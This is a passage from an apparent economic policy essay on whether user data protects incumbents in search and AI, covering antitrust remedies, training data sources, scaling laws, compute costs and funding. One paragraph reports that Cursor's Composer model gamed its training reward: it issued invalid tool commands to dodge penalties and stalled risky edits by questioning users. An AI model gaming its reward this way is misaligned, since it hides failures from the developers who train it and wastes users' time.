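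Klein and colleagues measured the quality of search results, and Allcott and colleagues also measured how people responded to it. In February 2023 Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing, and many commentators expected this to win users from Google. By September 2024 Google still had about 90% of the world search market. Klein and colleagues see this as a sign that a better algorithm can't make up for a shortage of data. But it is at least as consistent with most people never having found out whether Bing had improved.

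Together, the experiments suggest that shared data could make a tiny search engine much better without bringing it many users. Calling data sharing "necessary" probably overstates its role, because the Cliqz experiment shows that data help, but not that a company needs shared data to succeed.

### What the American court found and ordered

In August 2024 the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for general search and for text advertisements in search results. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), the court reasoned that Google's contracts with phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers shut competitors out of a large part of the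 market, which denied them the scale they needed to improve. The court had to decide how much of Google's lead came from these illegal contracts, which is a different question from how much came from data.

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the case, called click-and-query data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". Like the Cliqz experiment, the evidence showed a much larger difference for unusual queries. Google received about 90% of all queries and Bing about 6%, but when an expert for the plaintiffs examined a sample of queries, 93% had been seen only by Google and about 5% only by Bing. These figures measure how much data Google's competitors lack, but not how much that data would improve their results. Mehta also found ample evidence that Google had kept its position partly through lawful means, such as better results and constant innovation.

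In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some data with "qualified competitors". They can obtain part of its search index once and user data at least twice. The user data includes which links people click and how long they hover over them. Google must also supply competitors with finished search results for five years, but each can use these for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year. The order excludes user data that Google uses to train the generative AI in its search engine.

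The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues in its commentary that two deliveries of data are too few, because Google says that 15% of the queries it receives each day are new. The copy of the index will also lack Google's signals of which pages are popular or high quality. These criticisms are reasonable if the aim is to help competitors answer rare and recent queries, where the evidence suggests they need help.

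Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or offer choice screens. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because he expected AI companies to put pressure on Google's search business. The contracts can't be exclusive or last more than a year. If Allcott and colleagues are right, refusing choice screens did competitors little harm, but allowing the payments matters much more, because Google can keep buying the default position that stops people from trying other search engines.

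Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in February. By July, the department and the states were asking the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

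The order to share data remains in force during the appeal, but it has been slow to take effect. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May to suspend it because the sharing was "still months away" and so could not yet harm Google. Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026) notes that Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data. A technical committee also has to recommend privacy safeguards before sharing begins.

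### How the European duty to share has worked

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on very large online platforms, has required Google to share search data since March 2024. Google's first programme included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, adds that Google released the data once a quarter, so they were 4.5 months old on average, and gave location only by country.

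The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports no meaningful uptake of the data Google offered, and puts the share of unique queries that Google removed at between 90% and 100%. DuckDuckGo's *Roadblocks to Competition* estimated the share at about 99%, although DuckDuckGo is a competing search engine that wants the data. The Cliqz experiment helps explain the lack of interest. Google's filter removed the rare queries, for which more data helps a small search engine, and kept the popular ones, for which Cliqz needed only a fifth of the data it already had.

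Rare queries are also the hardest to share safely, because people type names, addresses and passwords into search engines. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to use a different method, under which it must remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and bank account numbers. Google must also make details such as location vague enough that each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, type of device and language. Queries that combine ordinary words in unusual ways should now remain in the shared data, but many of the rarest queries still won't.

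Competitors will be able to receive data as little as seven days after a search, for up to five years, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it. AI chatbots that search the web also qualify if they meet conditions such as having at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They can use the data to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models, so the order will provide little evidence about whether search data would help anyone build a better model.

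Google must start sharing search data under the new rules in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google challenged the order in court in September 2026 and asked the judges to suspend it, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). DuckDuckGo objects that competitors must pass outside audits before they receive any data, while nobody outside Google audits its figures on costs and on how much data it filters out (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). The legal duty to share is more than two and a half years old, but it has not yet been a fair test of data sharing because the data shared so far lacked most of what competitors needed.

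### Evidence from outside search

Fewer studies measure the value of data in services other than search. Klein and colleagues cite work by Bajari and colleagues (2019) on forecasting models at Amazon. The forecasts became more accurate as the data covered a longer period, but each extension helped less than the one before. This resembles the pattern for popular queries at Cliqz. The Amazon finding also suggests that a newer company could gain some of the same advantage by staying in business and keeping its records.

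Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, looked at proprietary data of all kinds, not only user data. They contacted 2,517 AI start-ups, and 325 responded. Among those that answered a question about their training data, 56% used some of their own proprietary data, and 79% used data from their customers. The researchers then compared these answers with the venture capital each company raised between January 2019 and May 2020, for the 159 companies with information on both.

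Start-ups with proprietary data raised more money, even when the researchers compared similar companies and controlled for age, location and earlier funding. They also corrected for differences between the start-ups that answered the survey and those that did not. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Taken literally, the main estimate is that start-ups with proprietary data raised about 15 times as much, with a plausible range from about twice to more than 100 times.

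Proprietary data may not have caused the difference. Talented founders might find it easier both to obtain unusual data and to impress investors. Funding also reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong about how long an advantage will last. Even if they are right, a start-up can have valuable data without having many users. A few thousand well-chosen medical scans could be more useful to a company that makes diagnostic software than millions of ordinary clicks.

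## Where the training data of today's language models comes from

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, so a developer can train one before it has any users. A search engine, by contrast, can learn what people click on only by serving them. Developers of language models also train on data from their users, but this is one of several sources.

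European law has made it easier to find out what language models are trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Developers fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a minimum.

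Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic trained the model on public data sets, web pages that its own crawler collected, licensed works, private data sets from other companies, user data, material generated by AI models, and printed texts it had bought. The text came to more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which puts it in the highest size range on the summary form. Anthropic doesn't give the proportions, so readers can't tell from the summary which sources mattered most.

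Other developers' disclosures are patchy. Before Anthropic filed, Maynard, who built a data set of the summaries, had found them for only 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the lab could find no summary, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several Google models.

### Text and code from the public web

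Anyone training a language model can start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 paper by Abbott and Marar from the free-market Mercatus Center, puts its size at 50 billion pages. The paper also mentions The Pile, which combines 22 collections of text, and LAION, which has 5.85 billion images with captions. Leading developers use much of the same material. Anthropic names Common Crawl among its sources for Claude Opus 5, along with data sets from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public internet content as the first of the company's three main sources.

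The classic evidence on how much the quantity of text matters is from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They summarised the results in a formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

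Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the third term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which is a cut of 18%. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. With their published numbers, its loss is

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

Another 1.4 trillion tokens would reduce this by about 0.03, or 1.5%.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected these estimates in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted those points poorly and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow. They estimated β at 0.37, so doubling the training data cuts the data term by 22%. But they estimated a smaller data term, about 0.08 for Chinchilla, so the doubling would reduce the loss by only 0.02.

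On the logarithmic curve often used for user data, a tenfold lead in data is worth the same at any scale. In the corrected formula, the lead's value falls to 43% of what it was once both companies have ten times as much data. A developer that runs short of text can also reuse what it has. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text.

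The formula treats all tokens from the same mixture of text as equally useful, and it covers only pre-training. A developer can't use it to estimate how useful a thousand medical case notes or a million chatbot conversations would be. Abbott and Marar cite several studies in which models trained on small, high-quality data sets beat larger models, so careful selection can make up for some lack of data.

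### Blocked crawlers and licensed archives

The web is a shared source of training data only while websites allow crawlers. A site's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI says site owners can use this file to keep out its crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects such instructions "where appropriate" and doesn't try to get past paywalls or passwords. Radsch (2026) reports in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that Cloudflare, which carries about 20% of global web traffic, has begun to block AI crawlers by default.

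Blocking crawlers affects some developers more than others. Publishers lose little by refusing a start-up's crawler, but many depend on Google for readers. Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that publishers can't keep their articles out of the AI answers at the top of Google's results without risking their place in the results below. Google's position in search therefore gives it access to text that others might have to pay for.

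A company that crawled a site before it closed to crawlers still has its copy. A newcomer can find some of the same pages in old versions of Common Crawl, but not those the site has published since.

Developers can also buy training data. According to Radsch, the discussion site Reddit made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI for a steady supply of new posts. Ten deals of that size would cost $600 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. Reddit also blocked other search engines, so for a time only Google's could show its latest discussions.

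It is hard to know how much licensed text improves a model. High prices suggest that buyers expect some benefit, but Radsch notes that developers tend to make deals with the publishers most likely to sue them, so part of the price may be for avoiding a lawsuit. Rich companies can buy more licences, and they can also better afford to use text whose legal status is uncertain. Microsoft and Google each promise to cover business customers' costs if someone sues those customers for copyright infringement over its AI's output, which a small developer could hardly do.

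However, Radsch reviewed the public information on these deals and found that exclusive licences were "extraordinarily rare". This fits Abbott and Marar's argument that the owner of an archive has every reason to sell it to several developers. Competitors can therefore usually license the same data if they can afford it, but a fee of $60 million is still enough to exclude many people.

### Examples written or rated by paid people

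A model that has only learned to predict web text may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers from best to worst. They then train the model to produce the kind of answer that people ranked highly.

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used data from about 40 contractors to train a model with 1.3 billion weights to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. A fairly small amount of suitable data outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size, at least for this purpose.

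Any developer with enough money can hire contractors, although doctors or mathematicians cost more than general workers. But most of the questions in the experiment came from people already using OpenAI's models through its API. A developer without users would have had to guess what people wanted to ask.

### Users' posts and conversations

The 2015 claim applies most directly to companies that own a large platform and train on what people post there. Radsch gives several examples. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and X, formerly Twitter, shared its users' posts with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Microsoft used data from LinkedIn, Bing and GitHub. Google owns YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and has told other companies that training on those videos breaks its rules.

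Abbott and Marar reply that anyone can scrape public posts. This is often technically true, but X and YouTube both forbid scraping, and X has also restricted its API. Abbott and Marar also go too far in stating that OpenAI's GPT-3 and xAI's Grok were trained entirely on public web data. The source they cite for Grok mentions both public repositories and X, and xAI did not have the same access to X as everyone else.

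Chatbot conversations are a newer kind of user data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic train on them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that OpenAI improves ChatGPT by further training it on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that this training is on by default for the free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers or API users unless they choose to share it.

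Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. To keep using Claude, people with free, Pro and Max accounts had to choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. The policy excludes business customers. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use the data unless people turned the setting off. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that consumers could still control the setting in July 2026, and its summary for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the model was trained on user data.

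The change is also a rough test of whether a developer needs users' conversations to build a leading model. Abbott and Marar list Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five best language models in November 2024, when Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only with their explicit consent. Anthropic therefore built a leading model with little of this data. It still wanted more, and told users that their chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, but didn't say how much they would help.

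### What coding tools learned from their users

Coding tools provide better measurements because a programmer who accepts, deletes or complains about a suggestion gives the tool's maker an immediate sign of whether it was useful. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, has trained models on these reactions.

One of its models, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and offers to do it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained Tab with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the programmer has a chance *p* of accepting, the average reward for making the suggestion is

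0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of success.

Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of programmers' reactions to learn from. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer bad suggestions.

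Cursor later used the same approach on Composer, a model that can carry out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report the results of tests that compared versions of the model on real users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

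These gains are small, but a company that can produce a new version every five hours might accumulate many of them. Cursor says it uses real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. User data may therefore be more valuable for learning what people want than for learning how to program.

The data also become outdated quickly. This kind of training works best on reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. An archive of old reactions would therefore give a leader limited help, and a competitor wouldn't need to match it. But the competitor would need many active users, because the reactions are noisy and each round of Composer's training uses billions of tokens.

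More user reactions don't necessarily make a model better. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its software tools. Composer then learned to give invalid commands when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor had to find and correct both problems, which took skill as well as data.

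Cursor's data have since been used to train a much larger model, Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor and Musk's company SpaceXAI trained it together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with AI agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the release to July 2026. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, SpaceX had exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The price also covered Cursor's product, staff and customers, so it is poor evidence of what the data are worth.

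Cursor hasn't published a version of Grok 4.5 trained without the user data, which would be the natural comparison. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares that later model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on seven tests, and Fable 5.1 did better on four. On Cursor's own programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% and Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%. Grok 4.7 was slightly ahead on another programming test and well ahead on legal work. Its data may have helped it a great deal, but they didn't give it a clear lead even in programming, where Cursor had the most data.

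### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't require users if a computer can check the work. A developer can give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a broken program and tests that the repaired version must pass. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, provided strong evidence for this method. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without first showing it human examples of how to reason. This training required no chatbot conversations and raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

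Such tasks become less useful as models improve, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. For Grok 4.5, Cursor needed tasks that even frontier models failed. Engineers specified each problem and how to check the solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested the software the model would practise in. Cursor estimates that some of these practice environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor's earlier *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributed that model's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

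Anyone can write a few checkable tasks, but a company with a strong model can produce many more. This creates a feedback loop that depends on good models and computing power rather than many users. By July 2026, Thompson saw competition for verifiable data as increasingly central to the AI race (*xAI*, a collection of Stratechery articles).

No program can reliably check whether advice is kind or an essay is interesting, so developers still need people to judge these. Even in programming, tests can show that code works but not whether its user will like it.

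### Text generated by models, and distillation

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. OpenAI increasingly uses this synthetic data, for example to add material in areas where real data are scarce. Anthropic used AI-generated text and images to train Claude Opus 5.

Abbott and Marar cite MIT researchers who got better results training an image system entirely on synthetic pictures than on the corresponding real ones. But the generator that made the synthetic pictures was trained on real images. Abbott and Marar also acknowledge that synthetic data can't fully replace real data, and that models trained too heavily on other models' output can deteriorate, a problem called model collapse.

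For this reason, Radsch regards synthetic data as a by-product of other data and doubts that it will help small companies catch up. This argument is persuasive if a company has to build its own generator, but less so if it can use somebody else's, as in distillation.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a direct test of distillation. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on the mathematics competition. DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, far fewer than a developer needs for pre-training, generated with the help of its own stronger model, R1. This version scored 72.6%. For the smaller model, distillation took fewer resources and worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

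American developers have used their competitors' models too. *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models*, a newsletter item that cites The Verge, reports that Musk testified in a federal court in California that xAI had used OpenAI's models to improve its own. xAI already had access to the vast collection of posts on X, so the answers from OpenAI's models apparently offered something those posts did not.

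Developers of closed models try to prevent this kind of copying. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a June 2026 Anthropic document, which states that using Claude to develop competing models breaks Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic had also added safeguards that made Claude less helpful for some work on building frontier models. A developer can close the accounts of people who break its terms, but it can't take back the answers they have already collected.

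Distillation also weakens the data feedback loop. If conversations with millions of users have taught ChatGPT to give clearer explanations, another company can train a student model on those explanations without access to the conversations. But Anthropic generated some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 with models it had not released, which nobody outside the company could distil.

A company can also start from an open-weight model and add its own data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Composer 2.5 came third in an independent ranking of coding agents. Cursor had users but didn't have to pay to pre-train a model, so the company that holds the user data can be different from the one that trains the original model.

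### Whether combined data protect large companies

Radsch draws the opposite conclusion from Abbott and Marar, using much of the same evidence. Radsch argues that studying one data set at a time misses the advantage of combining them. A large company can train a model on its users' posts, buy data licences to improve it, and put it into products that hundreds of millions of people already use, who then generate more data. The better model also produces better synthetic data, and the company controls the terms on which others can use its platforms. Few competitors could replace all of these data sets at once, even if each one might have a substitute.

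Google is Radsch's main example. It has 15 services with more than 500 million users each, and can use what it learns from one to improve AI in the others. Radsch criticises the American court's remedies for concentrating on search and doing little about how Google's data benefits its AI.

Radsch explains coherently how an advantage could build up, but doesn't measure how much better the combination makes a model. SpaceXAI doesn't fit the theory well. It can draw on posts from X, programmers' work in Cursor and its own chatbot, yet Grok 4.7 had no clear lead over a model from Anthropic, which owns neither a social network nor a search engine. One example can't refute the theory, since Grok might have been worse without these data, but it suggests that other things matter at least as much.

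Abbott and Marar rely mainly on the record of new companies. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, had already observed that the largest platforms had failed to use their data to beat OpenAI's ChatGPT. Abbott and Marar add that by November 2024, 17 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its competitors in 2023. Many of these laboratories had no large platform. This is good evidence that a lack of user data didn't stop companies from entering the market, but weaker evidence about staying at the frontier, because the 17 laboratories had caught up with a model that was more than a year old.

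Their conclusion also depends partly on how they define a barrier. They count a cost as a barrier only if consumers would be better off under a policy to remove it, and they don't count the need for capital when investors are willing to provide it. Their examples of successful fundraising are Anthropic, which had raised $5 billion by March 2024, and the French start-up Mistral, which had raised $553 million. These companies did get the data they needed. But most universities, charities and small firms could never raise such sums, so it makes little practical difference to them whether the cost counts as a barrier.

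Abbott and Marar have better evidence than Radsch on the narrower question of whether a company needs a large store of user data to build a strong model. Radsch's argument is stronger on licence costs and legal risk, which favour wealthy companies whether or not they have many users. Radsch also accepts that licensed data are unlikely to be decisive while the deals remain non-exclusive. If exclusive deals became common, Abbott and Marar's case would be much weaker, because they assume that newcomers can buy the same data as everyone else.

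## Who builds the strongest models, and what else keeps rivals out

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the companies that held the most user data in 2015, only Google is clearly ahead today, which is evidence against the idea that user data decides who leads in AI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have the two highest scores on an index that combines many tests, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

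| Developer | User data when it began to build language models | Best models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Searches, YouTube, Gmail, Maps | Among the top three developers |
| OpenAI | None | Among the top three |
| Anthropic | None | Among the top three |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | Outside the top three |
| Amazon | Shopping and voice-assistant records | Outside the top three |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Posts on X | Outside the top three, but ahead on some tests |
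| Alibaba | Shopping records | Some months behind |
| DeepSeek | None | Some months behind |
| Moonshot | None | Some months behind |
| Z.ai | None | Some months behind |

OpenAI and Anthropic both built leading models before they had large consumer services. User data from those services may help them stay among the leaders, but it can't explain how they got there. According to *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study by Korinek and Vipra (2024) published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, OpenAI bet on large language models before anyone else, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

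Google fits the 2015 claim, but it also had most of the other advantages a developer could want. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it makes its own AI chips. Data alone also can't explain why Google was behind in 2023 but had caught up three years later, because it already had enormous stores of user data in 2023. At the end of that year, Google received only about 7% of spending on generative AI, while 69% went to OpenAI's models through ChatGPT and Microsoft's products.

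Meta is a hard case for the claim. It had two of the world's largest social networks, and in 2024 it was reportedly stockpiling hundreds of thousands of AI chips, yet its first Llama model was clearly below the frontier in February 2023. By November 2024 Meta was closer. In a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, a model that is Δ points ahead should win a vote with probability

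1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Llama 3.1 was 73 points behind OpenAI's best model, so people should have preferred its answer about 40% of the time. Meta might have done even worse without its data. Alternatively, social media posts may be excellent for choosing advertisements, which is what much commercial AI did in 2015, but less useful for teaching a model to write code. Either way, Meta had chips and money as well as data, so its result is hard to reconcile with the view that a single input decides who builds the strongest model.

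Microsoft owned Bing, LinkedIn and GitHub, and still put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic. These companies evidently didn't think their own data made outside developers irrelevant, though they may simply have been spreading their risk.

Ten companies are too few to show whether user data help on average. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba started with large stores of user data, and the other five did not. If three of the ten were picked at random for the top three places, there would be a 50% chance that at most one of them had a large store, so the actual result is no evidence either way. Even if companies with large stores had taken all three places, the chance of that happening by luck would be about 8%, which most researchers would consider too high to rule luck out.

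The table also omits most of the failures. Inflection AI, a start-up without a large platform, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. Among companies with large platforms, Baidu was one of the three that Fortune named in 2015, but Korinek and Vipra did not list it among the Chinese developers close to the leaders in 2024. A fair count would include every company that tried, but two successes are enough to refute the absolute claim that nobody can reach the frontier without a store of user data.

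### The cost of staying at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had access to a great deal of money. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing by a factor of 3.09 a year. If that growth continued, a comparable training run in 2026 would cost

$130 million × 3.09³ ≈ $3.8 billion

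This figure is only an extrapolation, and it is well above the hundreds of millions of dollars given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such estimates usually cover the final training run but not the trial runs before it.

A developer's total spending is a better measure of what a competitor would have to match. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A competitor with fewer customers would not have to match all of this, because it would need fewer chips to serve them, but its research and training would cost just as much.

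This creates economies of scale. If a company spends *F* on developing a model and *c* on serving each customer, its average cost per customer is

*F*/*n* + *c*

where *n* is the number of customers. With *F* at $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and a company with 500 million has to recover $2. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, which should attract more customers. The result resembles the data feedback loop, but it would work even if the company deleted every conversation.

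Rising development costs also limit how many companies can survive. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after paying to serve their customers, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $10 billion. The market can then support six developers. If the cost triples while earnings double, it can support four. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They couldn't tell whether costs or earnings would rise faster, and that is still unclear.

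### Chips and data centres

A developer with enough money still has to find the chips. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosures about its electricity capacity to estimate its compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025 and has since rented more from its competitor xAI. According to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

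This deal shows that a developer doesn't need to own its data centres, and that owning them doesn't guarantee a lead, since xAI had built Colossus to compete with companies like Anthropic. But renting is risky when the provider is also a competitor. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own models, which Korinek and Vipra thought gave it the power to strangle OpenAI.

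Google depends less on others because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire stock earlier in the year. Google's chip supply is a strong alternative explanation for its recovery since 2023.

Chinese developers appear to be short of chips rather than data. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, which would suggest that buyers there can't easily do without them. Alibaba has far more user data than Anthropic had when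 it started, so if Alibaba's models are behind, a shortage of chips is a more plausible reason than a shortage of data.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the big cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

The leaders probably can't keep growing this fast, however. Total investment in AI is close to $1 trillion a year, about 1% of the world's economic output. To keep quadrupling the supply of compute, the industry would have to more than double that investment every year, while the cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Slower growth at the top would give other developers time to catch up. But Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to the leading developers,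 so they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of it, which would leave less for everyone else.

### Investors and skilled staff

OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, as GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported.

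A large share for two companies doesn't prove that others lacked funding, because the total was also a record. The figure also excludes Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of their profits. But it does show roughly what a new competitor faces. Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for 2025, which Epoch AI took from reporting by The Information, were for revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. A newcomer would need investors willing to accept such losses for years. Some of the likeliest may already have promised not to invest, since OpenAI insisted that investors in its October 2024 round, including Nvidia, not fund its competitors.

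A newcomer with enough money can still enter the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was third in the ranking Korinek and Vipra used. They take this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. That conclusion is fair for billionaires, but it offers much less reassurance to a university or a medium-sized company. By 2026 the necessary sums were far larger.

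Skilled staff are scarce partly because compute is scarce. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments, and they learn from working with other experts. A newcomer therefore often has to hire people from the leading companies and pay them extra to move. Universities have trouble competing, and the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

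But experts can leave a company and take their knowledge with them. Prüfer and Schottmüller argued that a company could hire Google's engineers and still lack Google's user data. Anthropic's founders didn't face that problem when they left OpenAI, because they could collect public text and buy compute. In language models, expertise seems to have been a serious barrier to rivals, but also one of the easiest advantages for the right people to take to a new company.

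### Getting a model to customers

A company with popular products can put its model in front of people who would never look for one. Google has added AI to Gmail and Google Docs, and Microsoft has added it to Office. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that such companies can favour their own models, bundle them with existing products and make switching harder. In the search experiments, people similarly stayed on a default search engine without ever trying another.

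Google's billions of users would be valuable in this way even if it never trained a model on their data. Observers might therefore credit Google's data for success that comes from its user base. A policy that made Google share its data would not affect its distribution.

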